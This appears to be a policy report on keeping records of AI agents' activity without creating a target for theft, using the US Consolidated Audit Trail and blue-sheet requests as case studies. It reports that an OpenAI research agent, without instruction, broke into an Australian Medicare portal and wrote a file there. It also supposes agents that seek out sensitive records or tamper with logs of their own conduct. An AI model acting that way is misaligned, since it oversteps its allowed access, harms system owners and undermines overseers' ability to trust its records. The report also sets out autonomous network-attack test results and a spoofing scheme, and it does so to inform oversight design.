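# Monitoring AI agents without creating a prime target for attackers

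## What supervisors need to record about AI agents, and why the records attract attackers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or calling software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Firms and individuals use agents to trade, buy goods, negotiate and run software. The authorities that oversee these activities, such as financial regulators, competition authorities and consumer agencies, therefore depend on records to supervise conduct that no person watched as it happened.

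The records are hazardous to keep because they include people's financial details, plans and passwords. The obvious design is a central store, a single database into which all supervised firms copy their records, as stockbrokers do for the US Consolidated Audit Trail. It gives a supervisor the widest view, but it also puts all the records in one place for a thief to steal. Other designs leave the records with firms, seal them against alteration, compute on them without pooling them, or publish only deliberately imprecise statistics. Each gives up some supervision for safety, and how much depends on what the records contain and how supervisors use them.

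### What an agent's record holds

An activity record is a stored entry of what an agent did, when, for whom and with what result. "For whom" is harder than it sounds. The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal, and the same commercial model may be working for two rival principals at the same moment. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore separate the model from the agent instance: one running copy with its own user, history, memory and set of tools. A useful record names the instance and then ties it to a person or company that a court could summon. Chan and colleagues call this second step identity binding. It consists of checking a legal identity and then linking that identity to the instance or to its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when somebody has a legal reason to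 ask, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. (The intermediary's list of names is then itself worth stealing, though it is a much smaller prize than the full records.)

Besides identity, supervisors need to record the principal's instructions, the agent's tool calls (requests to other software, such as a bank's payment service), the data those tools returned, messages to and from other agents, the reasoning the model wrote out between steps, the credentials it used, and the payments it made. Sensitive material appears in all of these. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, explain that checking the agent's final answer no longer protects private data, because the data passes through the database query, the rows that come back, the arguments of a tool call and the agent's scratch notes long before the agent gives an answer. Agents also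 carry memory from one session to another, and they often have wider permissions than the task requires.

An activity record reveals more than a trade report. Suppose a manufacturer tells its agent to buy 500 tonnes of steel for up to $900 a tonne, and to finish by Friday because the warehouse is nearly empty. The agent pays $840. A trade report would give the goods, the quantity, the price, the time and the two parties. The activity record would also include the $900 limit, the deadline, the empty warehouse, the sellers the agent approached and turned down, and possibly the access token it used to pay. A seller who read it before the next purchase would know how high a price it could demand. The record may also hold messages from people at the other firms, who never agreed to be supervised.

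Nobody currently records all of this, partly because of the expense. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with other agents would be impractically expensive. Even a bank willing to pay would find the data spread across several companies that do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen want firms to log most heavily where the stakes are highest. They also want a shared format that records which model ran, which tools it called and which data it touched, and that includes rules on access and retention from the start. The need is growing. By their figures, tools that let agents edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% to 65% of agent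 tools between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Five things a supervisor does with the records

Whether a slimmer record is good enough depends on what the supervisor needs to do with it. From here on, this report judges records by their oversight power, meaning how well a supervisor can use them to do the following five tasks.

| Task | What the supervisor does | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
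| Measure totals | Adds up activity across firms | Finds what share of one day's orders in a stock came from agents |
| Match known patterns | Tests records against a form of misconduct already described | Finds agents that place large orders and cancel them before they trade, to fake demand |
| Search for unknown patterns | Looks for misconduct that nobody has described yet | Notices that rival shops' pricing agents are keeping prices high by some new means |
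| Identify who is responsible | Links actions to a principal, across firms if necessary | Finds that forty ticket-buying agents at nine retailers all serve one reseller |
| Reconstruct an event | Puts actions in order and works out what caused what | Establishes which agent's sale began a five-minute price collapse, and what prompted it |

A supervisor can measure totals without names or complete records. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers cope with heavy traffic by logging perhaps one data packet in a thousand, and a sample like that gives a decent estimate of volume. It isn't enough to reconstruct a collapse, because it would almost certainly omit the order that began it. Matching a known pattern takes detailed records, but the supervisor can write the test in advance and, at least in principle, send it to wherever the records are stored.

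An analyst searching for unknown patterns cannot know in advance which fields will matter or which firms to ask, and so wants access to all the raw data. This is the strongest argument for a central store. Identifying who is responsible requires less data but still needs some link between firms, because each of the nine ticket retailers sees only four or five ordinary customers.

### Theft, misuse and alteration

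Outsiders may steal the records. Criminals would want the credentials and payment details, competitors would want the price limits and trading strategies, and foreign intelligence services would want to know who buys what from whom. Stolen credentials spread the damage, because a thief with a working access token can act as the agent.

Insiders can misuse the records without breaking in. An official at the supervisor, a contractor who runs the database or an employee of a reporting firm could trade ahead of an agent's standing instructions, sell a company's bidding limits to a rival, or look up a neighbour's purchases. Encryption protects the data from outsiders but does little against insiders whose jobs give them the decryption keys. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a partial remedy, purpose-based access control, in which the system checks each request against the purpose for which the data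 were collected, though a dishonest insider can still give a false purpose.

Alteration and deletion harm the supervisor more than the people in the records. A firm under investigation has the most obvious motive to tamper with records, and it often controls the only copy. An intruder may want to erase the traces of a theft or add entries that incriminate somebody else. A monitored agent might seek out records that would help with its task. A purchasing agent, for example, could use a file of sellers' lowest acceptable prices. An agent might also tamper with records of its own conduct if its training had rewarded it for appearing to follow the rules.

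An incident in Australia illustrates the first of these motives. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, had the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, although nobody had told it to attack anything.

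The direct harm seems to have been small. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent had reached both public and non-public files, but that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had deleted data, but the agent had created a small test file on the server and read it back. An intruder that can write to a machine is partway to changing what the machine stores, although this agent did not tamper with its own records.

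OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review that covered billions of agent runs. The review was possible only because OpenAI had stored records of those runs, but no one had read them for almost two months. OpenAI did not warn Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. Staff there opened the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security argues that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources could not see its own agent at work on someone else's system in real time, companies without dedicated monitoring should assume that they cannot either.

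### The falling price of an attack

A store of records is safe, in the economic sense, when breaking in costs more than the contents are worth. AI has been lowering that cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them unaided. In April 2026, AISI reported the first success on a small, weakly defended network, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

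The institute then built a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Eight months after the April result, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the costs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 in computing and took 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and its fastest run cost about $50.

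These figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The dollar amounts also cover only model use, not the work of choosing a victim or selling what is stolen. Still, Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security agencies recommend but that a good number of real firms neglect.

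Safeguards on commercial models are not enough either, because some capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that an earlier fixed-length test cost AISI about $85 with two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, but a patient criminal can wait that long.

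*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory since September 2026, with lower costs for the attackers. The agency added that none of the exploited weaknesses was new, so ordinary good practice still helps a lot. Cheap attacks make a central store of records more dangerous, but they also make scattering records among hundreds of firms somewhat less safe, since an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can afford to try many of them.

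### What the law requires, and why firms may still record too little

European law will require part of this recording. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging that works throughout the system's life. Under Articles 19 and 26, the maker and the organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act therefore creates no central store of logs, though an authority can obtain the maker's logs with a reasoned request under Article 21.

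The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Several technical drafts on agent logging still give the original date. The list of high-risk uses includes scoring a person's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but it does not mention share trading or negotiating a purchase. Many of the agents that concern a market supervisor will therefore fall outside the Act's logging duty even after 2027, although financial rules on algorithmic trading may separately require records.

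Other laws discourage firms from keeping these records. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls this the "telemetry paradox" (telemetry is the data a running system produces about itself). A firm has to watch an agent closely to secure it, but close watching means collecting more personal data, which privacy law regulates. Legislators wrote the older statutes with telephone calls and stored emails in mind, so a firm often cannot tell in advance whether its logs will be lawful, and it logs less as a result.

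One of ICLE's examples is a hospital whose agent helps process insurance claims. The hospital needs the agent's tool calls and reasoning to catch billing anomalies, or instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, but these logs contain health information that it must keep to a minimum under US law. Another example is a software provider whose agent works for many customers. To spot an intruder moving from one customer's systems to the next, the provider needs a picture of normal behaviour across all of them, but each customer's contract may set a different limit on how long it can keep the same log. Regulators punish both inadequate safeguards on surveillance and excessive data retention. ICLE cites the US Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using surveillance technology without reasonable safeguards, and its order that the alcohol delivery firm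 Drizly delete data it no longer needed.

ICLE puts the economics in terms of the Gordon–Loeb model of security spending. Let *v* be the chance of a breach with no spending, *L* the loss if it happens, and *S(z, v)* the chance that remains after spending *z*. The firm chooses *z* to maximise

[*v* − *S(z, v)*] × *L* − *z*,

and so it spends until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Legal review and reserves for lawsuits add a surcharge *c* to every dollar of monitoring, and the firm now stops where the last dollar prevents 1 + *c* dollars of loss, which is sooner. Take invented numbers: an expected loss of $1 million that spending cuts to $1 million ÷ (1 + *z*/$100,000). With no surcharge the firm spends about $216,000. With a surcharge of 25% it spends about $183,000 on the monitoring itself, and the expected loss that remains rises from $316,000 to $354,000. ICLE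 adds that doubt about whether a firm may safely use its logs during an incident makes them seem less valuable too, which lowers spending further.

The logic is sound, but ICLE has no direct measurement of firms logging less for this reason. Its evidence is about related matters, such as a study that found that the EU's data protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest instead that monitoring is thin because what firms watch depends on their engineering budgets. If they are right, clearer law would help less than ICLE expects. Both causes probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each one does.

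ICLE would keep privacy rules but relax their limits on logs that serve mainly to detect breaches, are access-controlled and kept only briefly, and contain only unrevealing signals, such as tool-call metadata, error codes and authentication tokens. Tokens are an odd example because, although they reveal little about anyone's private life, a token that is still valid is among the most valuable things a thief could find in a log. ICLE itself warns that monitoring components can leak, citing research in which attackers extracted private information at much higher rates through filters and output monitors than by attacking the underlying model.

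### Protecting what goes in and what comes out

Even when the law clearly allows a supervisor to have the answer to its question, two things still need protection. One is the raw records used in the calculation, and the other is whatever a reader can work out from the output. Technical proposals often fail to distinguish between them.

Suppose three brokers' agents bought 40,000, 25,000 and 35,000 shares of a company in one day, and the supervisor wants the total. Secure multi-party computation, a protocol by which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, lets the brokers arrive at 100,000 without anyone learning another broker's figure from the messages exchanged. It also leaves no pooled store of inputs for an attacker to steal. But even when the protocol works perfectly, the exact total can reveal information about the inputs. The first broker can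 subtract its own 40,000 and learn that the other two bought 60,000 between them. If the third broker drops out the next day and the others repeat their purchases, the new total is 65,000, and anyone who reads both totals can infer the missing 35,000.

Protecting the output addresses that subtraction. The leading method is differential privacy, which Lahjouji and Colaco define as keeping the distribution of possible results almost the same when someone adds or removes one record. In practice, the publisher adds random noise. To protect a whole broker rather than a single record, the noise has to be large enough to hide all of that broker's trading, which would swamp a total from three brokers but might hardly show in a total from three thousand. In the ordinary version, though, someone first collects the true figures to add them up, and the noise does not protect that collection from a thief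 who reaches it.

A designer can combine the two by having the parties compute the total jointly and add the noise before anyone sees it. This works for a supervisor who is measuring totals, but not for one who has to name the reseller behind forty ticket-buying agents. That answer depends entirely on one party's records, and differential privacy is designed to prevent such answers.

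## The US Consolidated Audit Trail: what a central store can do and what it exposes

### Why the SEC built it

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, and shares in a few large companies briefly sold for a cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock market, and its counterpart for futures took almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because they had to collect and combine order records from many firms. The SEC had proposed a single audit trail twenty days after the crash.

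Until then it had relied on several separate sources of trading data. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers for decades answered questions about their trades on paper forms called blue sheets, which an electronic version replaced in the late 1980s. In 1996 a legal settlement obliged the brokers' self-regulatory body, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to build an order-by-order trail for shares listed on Nasdaq. A settlement in 2000 obliged a group of options exchanges to build one too. FINRA later extended its trail to all listed shares, but no system followed orders across the whole market. Merging the sources meant converting them to one format and then matching records that sometimes had no field in common, which was slow and produced errors.

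In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to create the Consolidated Audit Trail together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. In July 2024, fourteen years after the crash, they told the SEC that the trail was complete.

Even the finished trail would have missed an important part of the flash crash. The two agencies' joint account put much of the blame on one fund manager's automated sale of $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The trail covers shares and exchange-traded options but not futures, which the other agency regulates. A central store can cover only the markets that its legal powers reach. If an AI agent traded shares, futures and cryptocurrency for the same principal, a store like this one would record only the share trades.

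### How the trail follows an order

Suppose a pension fund asks broker A to buy 5,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange fills 3,000 shares, and broker B cancels the rest. The trail combines the records of these events into a single history in four steps.

1. Each firm records every event it handles, from receiving the order to passing it on, changing it, cancelling it or executing it. The record carries an identifier for the order, and broker A adds a code for the fund's account.
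2. Both sides report each hand-over. Broker A reports sending the order and broker B reports receiving it.
3. A central processor, a FINRA subsidiary called FINRA CAT, matches the two reports and joins one firm's records to the next firm's. The plan calls this a "daisy chain".
4. The processor gives the whole chain one order number. An investigator who starts from the 3,000-share trade can then follow it back to the account at broker A, or look up what happened to the other 2,000 shares.

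Another code, a pseudonymous identifier, links a customer's accounts at different brokers without naming the customer. The trail no longer collects customers' names, so an investigator who needs one has to ask the broker.

This process takes days. Firms must report by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the day after the trade, and the processor tells them about errors by noon. Supervisors get the raw records by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms have until the third morning to correct their mistakes, and the corrected, linked version is ready by 8 a.m. on the sixth day. The trail therefore helps supervisors work out what happened, but it could not help them stop a misbehaving agent during a five-minute price collapse.

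The extra detail matters most for spoofing, which is misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a share trades at about $10.00 and the lowest asking price is $10.02. A manipulator who wants to buy 1,000 shares uses broker A to offer 10,000 shares at each of three prices, $10.03, $10.04 and $10.05. Placing false orders at several prices is called layering. Other traders see 30,000 shares for sale, expect the price to fall, and lower their own prices. The manipulator buys 1,000 shares at $9.98 through broker B and cancels the orders at broker A. This saves only $40 compared with paying $10.02, but software can repeat the process all day.

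The electronic blue sheets contain only executed trades, so they would show an ordinary-looking purchase of 1,000 shares at $9.98 but not the offers to sell 30,000 shares, which are the evidence of manipulation. Broker A would see only a customer cancelling some orders, as honest traders routinely do, and broker B would see only a customer getting a good price. The audit trail contains the orders, the purchase and the cancellations, and the customer code links the two brokers' records. An analyst still has to show intent, usually by finding the same sequence many times.

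Clock differences limit what the trail can prove about cause and effect. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) summarises rules the SEC proposed in November 2026, which would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Two compliant firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. The daisy chain gives the sequence of events within a single order's life regardless of clock error, but if two rival agents at different firms react to each other within a few milliseconds, their timestamps alone may not show which acted first.

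### Volume and cost

The 2016 plan put the trail's expected intake at 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The trail took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, the latter more than ten times the planned figure. Part of the growth came from options quotes, which rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, by the SEC staff's count.

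Costs rose too, though less steeply. The SEC had estimated $55.8 million a year, and the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Divided by the volumes, the estimate comes to about $3.80 per million records, and the 2025 budget, using the 2024 volume, to about $1.60 per million. So each record seems to cost less to handle than planned, but there are far more records. The exchanges and FINRA later made a series of cuts that reduced the 2025 budget to about $188 million, and they set the 2026 budget at about $156 million.

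Some of that saving comes from slower linking and shorter storage. Rule changes in 2026 let the operators delete data after three years, and options dealers' quotes after six months. Deletion leaves less for a thief to steal, but it also removes the earliest records of a fraud discovered in its fourth year. An investigator would then have to go back to asking brokers one at a time for their own records, some of which they must keep for six years.

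This problem would probably be harder for a central store of AI agent records. An entry in the trail is a short row of fields such as a price, a quantity and a time, whereas an agent's activity record can run to many pages of text. The trail's designers were also wrong by a factor of ten even though they had decades of trading data to forecast from.

### Who can use the trail

The users work for the SEC, the exchanges, FINRA, the processor and outside contractors. InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) reports that the system must be able to support at least 3,000 simultaneous users. We can infer little from this capacity requirement about how many people log in on an ordinary day. In 2026, the SEC asked the public, among other things, whether the actual number of users should be published.

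The plan requires most of the controls that a security specialist would expect. Users log in individually with multi-factor authentication, and their jobs determine what they can open. The operators encrypt the data, log and monitor its use, and restrict remote access. Exchanges must keep the data away from staff who have no regulatory role. This matters because most exchanges are for-profit companies that compete with some of the firms in the trail. Nobody may use the pooled data commercially, though an exchange may use the data it reported itself for any lawful purpose.

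The controls are weakest once data leaves the system. Analysts at the SEC and the exchanges can download extracts to work on, which can create a few dozen smaller stores alongside the central one. The safety of a copy on an exchange's own computers depends on that exchange's security. The plan calls for security policies there that are "comparable" to the trail's own, though not necessarily identical, and the trail's security chief reviews them.

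In 2020, the SEC proposed requiring exchanges to analyse most of the data inside secured workspaces and capping how much they could take out. Lofchie, in *SEC Withdraws 14 Rulemaking Proposals*, lists this among the proposals that the SEC dropped, and notes that it would also have reduced the sensitive information that the trail collects. The SEC has since reduced that information by other means, but in its 2026 release it was still asking whether it should control what happens to data after a download.

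### Breaches elsewhere, and the fear of misuse

Critics of the trail usually begin with EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings. In 2016 hackers broke into it and copied earnings announcements that companies had submitted but not yet published. The SEC disclosed the intrusion in September 2017. In a January 2019 lawsuit, it alleged that traders had used the stolen documents to trade before at least 157 announcements, making a profit of at least $4.1 million.

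EDGAR is separate from the trail, which had not begun collecting data in 2016, so the intrusion is not evidence of a weakness in the trail's security. But it shows that criminals will attack a financial regulator for information that stays valuable for only a few hours. Most of the trail's records stay useful for longer than that. They arrive a day late, so a thief could not copy a trade as it happens, but a large fund may spend a week or more buying a big position in small pieces. A thief who read Monday's orders on Tuesday would have a good idea of what the fund would buy on Wednesday. Records of AI agents could be even more useful to a thief, because they might contain the plan itself, such as the steel buyer's $900 limit.

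The more recent case involved an insider. In July 2026 the press covered a report by the SEC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, about an employee, since retired, who had opened the enforcement division's case files from home with no legitimate need to see them. According to InvestmentNews, she wanted to show her adult son that the agency was investigating a particular matter, and left the room while he looked. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025 and later sent other images privately, including one that showed the contact details of an employee working on the case. She had also viewed a related investigation without authorization. Federal prosecutors declined to charge her or her son.

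Again, this was a different database, but the American Securities Association, a trade group of brokers and advisers that campaigns against the trail, treated the report as proof that a breach is inevitable when thousands of people have access to sensitive data. The group has every reason to publicise a breach of the trail itself, so its citing a breach of another database suggests that no breach of the trail is publicly known. Its more general point about insiders is fair, because no limit on downloads would have stopped the son from photographing a screen.

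The association also says each user can access every investor's trades, which seems to conflict with the plan's rule that access depends on a user's role. The concern extends beyond theft, since some critics think the government should not have such a file at all, however well it guards it. One group of plaintiffs is challenging the SEC's authority to require the trail, and the association has argued that the earlier collection of personal information violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

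The SEC has asked what would stop "a bad actor" on its own staff, or at an exchange, from singling someone out because of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Removing names makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Members of Congress, for instance, must publish their share trades with dates and approximate amounts. An official could search for an account that made the same trades on the same days, then use its customer code to find everything else the member had bought or sold, at any broker. Software that reviews the access logs might detect such a search, and the SEC has asked whether AI could do this. The software would have to distinguish abuse from legitimate investigation, though, even when both involve the same query.

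### What supervisors have done with it

The SEC's basic defence is that the trail is now the only source of order-level data across markets. FINRA switched off its older trail in September 2021. The SEC's MIDAS tool combines the exchanges' data feeds but cannot follow an order from the customer through the brokers to the exchange. Daily reports from the clearing houses, which settle trades, give net totals and mostly help investigators decide whom to question.

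SEC staff used the trail to reconstruct what happened when small investors drove up the price of the retailer GameStop in January 2021. The number of accounts trading the share each day rose from under 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000 on 27 January. Staff also tested the popular explanation that the price had soared because hedge funds that had bet against GameStop were forced to buy. They found that such purchases were a small part of the total, which they could not have established from any single broker's records.

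In December 2022 the SEC accused an employee of a large asset manager of tipping off a retired trader about the firm's coming orders so that the trader could trade ahead of them. It put the profits at $47 million or more and said its staff had used the trail to uncover the trading. This is close to a search for an unknown pattern, since the analysts had to notice that one person's trades repeatedly came just before those of someone at a different firm.

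For decades, regulators used blue sheets to catch insider trading, and they found layering before the trail was complete, so these examples do not prove that the trail is necessary. The SEC sued the trading firm Avalon FA for layering in 2017 and won before a jury two years later. But Avalon's orders went through one US broker, Lek Securities, which made them much easier to assemble than those in the two-broker scheme described above. The trail helps most when a scheme crosses firms and nobody yet suspects it. It is hard to say how many such schemes it has exposed, because the SEC chooses which cases to discuss and has not published a count of those it could have solved only with the trail.

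The exchanges have their own reason to defend it, since the law requires them to police their members' trading. When they suggested abolishing the cross-broker customer codes to save money, the New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that its exchanges still needed the codes to police trading effectively. Other industry representatives warned that without the codes, supervisors would send brokers many more requests for information. The American Securities Association wants the codes abolished because they let an official follow one investor wherever that investor trades, which is also why the exchanges want to keep them. A supervisor needs that ability to catch the manipulator in the spoofing example.

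### The 2026 review

In April 2026 the SEC published a concept release, a document that seeks views before the agency proposes any rule. In at least 90 numbered questions, the SEC asks first whether the trail is necessary at all, then whether to replace it with something new, whether both sides of a hand-over need to report it, and whether firms could report less often than daily. These changes would save money but weaken oversight somewhat. If only broker B reported the pension fund's order, for example, there would be no second record to expose a mistake or a lie.

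Much of the release concerns who should run the trail and pay for it. The exchanges and FINRA own it jointly and have one vote each. FINRA says this gives four groups of affiliated exchanges 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers pay two-thirds of the fees but have no vote. A federal appeals court threw out an earlier funding scheme in July 2025, and under the present one the operators may not bill brokers after March 2028. The SEC depends on the trail but does not have to fund it, and brokers argue that this has left nobody with a strong reason to keep costs down.

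The comment period closed in June, and the answer came quickly by regulatory standards. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reported in August that hundreds of comments had arrived and that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, intended to rescind the 2012 rule. The formal proposal followed on 20 November. As Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, explains, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or to a body that it appoints, and Congress would pay for the system out of the SEC's budget. (The SEC recovers that budget through fees on trading, so investors would still bear much of the cost.)

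Nearly every interested party seems to like the idea. FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had all favoured public funding, according to Legis1. SIFMA, the main trade body for large brokers, expressed its support in *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (Traders Magazine, 2026). Even the American Securities Association welcomed the proposal, while repeating that the trail had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

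The association's support is odd on security grounds, because both of the lapses that critics cite, EDGAR and the case files, happened at the SEC, which would own the trail under the proposal. The change might be small in practice, since SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could keep operating the system. Security could depend more on how much access the exchanges keep, which the industry is still contesting. Fewer institutions with access would mean fewer downloaded copies and fewer insiders, but exchanges that lost access would find it harder to police trading across markets. Nasdaq and Cboe want equal access for all exchanges. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

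## Leaving records with firms and requesting them when needed

In a request-based audit, firms keep the records and hand over specified ones when a supervisor asks. US stock market supervisors relied on this design for decades before the Consolidated Audit Trail. They have gone back to it for customers' names, which the trail no longer collects.

### How a blue sheet request works

The electronic blue sheet system is still the main way to ask a broker for records. The SEC and FINRA send requests through an online portal that FINRA runs, and the New York Stock Exchange has a similar system. In a typical request, the regulator asks the broker to list every account that traded a particular share during a given period. For each trade, the broker returns the date, price, quantity, venue and account number. If the trade was for a customer, the broker adds the customer's name, address, taxpayer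 number and employer, and the date the account opened. An investigator looking into insider trading would want to know if a buyer works for the company's law firm or opened an account the week before a takeover.

Brokers have ten business days to reply to a blue sheet request. Supervisors can ask for a faster reply but cannot insist on one. The reply also leaves out orders, quotes and cancellations, so blue sheets are of little use against spoofing.

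According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the agency made 5,109 blue sheet requests in 2024, sending brokers 201,605 letters, or about 39 per request. In 2014, before the consolidated audit trail existed, it made 3,722 requests. The trail did not make blue sheets obsolete, and blue sheets also cover bonds, which the trail leaves out.

The replies to these requests are also worth stealing. The Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group of brokers, exchanges and technology companies, told the SEC that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers, each linked to particular trades. FIF knew of no control that required the supervisor to encrypt them in storage. A request-based audit therefore reduces the sensitive data held by the supervisor but doesn't eliminate it, and the amount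 grows with each request.

### How the names left the trail

The original plan for the trail called for a database, separate from the trades, of customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and Social Security numbers. In 2020 the SEC let the operators leave out the Social Security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it let brokers leave out the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. Many brokers kept reporting them, probably because changing their software would have cost money. By September only about 12% of customer records had placeholders instead.

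In January 2026 the SEC ended the collection for everybody, including foreigners and companies, and ordered the operators to delete the data they already held or make it inaccessible to supervisors. The operators expected to save $7 million to $9 million a year. Under their outline schedule, they would delete the old data nine to twelve months after moving the remaining data to a new system, so some of the old names may still be there in 2027.

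The SEC said that criminals had become more skilled, and that someone with a customer's name, address and birth year might be able to impersonate that customer to a broker. It also said that supervisors could get the same details from brokers fairly efficiently, which made a central copy harder to justify.

The trail still needs a code that stays the same for one customer at every broker. Each broker puts the customer's Social Security number through a fixed scrambling function and sends the result, called a hash, to an isolated part of the system, which converts it into the customer code. Supervisors see this code, but brokers do not. Two brokers with the same customer produce the same hash, so the customer has the same code at both, and neither broker sends the number itself.

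FIF found that a thief who stole the hashes could work out many customers' Social Security numbers. Only a billion nine-digit numbers exist, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look for matches. FIF wanted the operators to stop keeping the hashes in their current form. The operators replied that without them the system could not recognise a customer it had seen before, and would issue a new code every time. They keep the hashes apart from everything else and give a few staff temporary access when something breaks. The SEC accepted this, though it has since asked the public whether the process needs more protection. The risk remains even though the trail is losing its list of names.

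### From a code to a name

Suppose the trail has recorded the manipulator from the spoofing example under customer code K71. Finding out who that is now takes four steps.

1. Surveillance software finds that K71 repeatedly places large sell orders at broker A, buys through broker B, and then cancels the sell orders. Nobody at the supervisor knows who K71 is.
2. An analyst looks up K71 in the trail's reference database and finds two account codes, A-204 at broker A and B-877 at broker B. Each broker made up its own code for reporting purposes, and it is not the customer's real account number.
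3. The analyst asks broker A who is behind A-204. One broker should be enough, since the customer is the same person at both, but a reply from broker B would be a useful check.
4. Broker A sends the name, address and birth year, and the analyst adds them to the trading history.

The third step is currently clumsy because the standard blue sheet has no field for the trail's account codes. The New York Stock Exchange says its exchanges send the codes with their requests so that brokers can find the right customers.

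This hybrid keeps most of the trail's usefulness for oversight. The trades remain in one place, so supervisors can still measure totals, match known patterns and search for unknown ones. They can also see that one customer is behind the activity at both brokers. Only the last step in identifying who is responsible has become slower.

Requesting records from firms works much less well when the supervisor starts from a name. Suppose a member of the public reports that a colleague is trading on inside information, but doesn't know which broker the colleague uses. Before the change, an analyst could type the colleague's name into the trail and have the customer code within minutes. Now the analyst may have to write to a large share of the 1,768 brokers that report to the trail, nearly all of which will have no record of the person. The SEC concedes that this could be impractical. The analyst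 can avoid it by getting the colleague's Social Security number elsewhere, since the trail's search tool still returns the code for one. A publicly traded company's equivalent tax number is in its annual report.

Foreign customers are harder to follow in either direction. Somebody who opens one account with a passport and another with a residence permit may get two customer codes and appear in the trail as two people. Analysts can no longer catch such errors by comparing names and addresses, but they can still see that an account is foreign, so they at least know to check.

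SIFMA raised the separate concern that once a supervisor learns who K71 is, it can keep following that person's trading indefinitely, even if the original suspicion proves unfounded. Keeping names with brokers protects customers nobody has asked about, but it does little for someone a supervisor has already identified. The SEC answered that the trail's rules on access and logging should prevent improper use.

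### Proposals for a faster system

Nearly everyone involved would like to replace blue sheets with something faster and safer. FIF and SIFMA have each outlined a system in which a supervisor would send account codes and receive only the matching customer details.

| | What the supervisor sends | Who passes it on | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sheets | A share and a period | FINRA or the New York Stock Exchange | To the supervisor, with names and trades together |
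| FIF's proposal | Account codes | FINRA | To the supervisor that asked |
| SIFMA's proposal | Account codes and trade dates | The trail's central processor | Encrypted, into a secure area of the trail |

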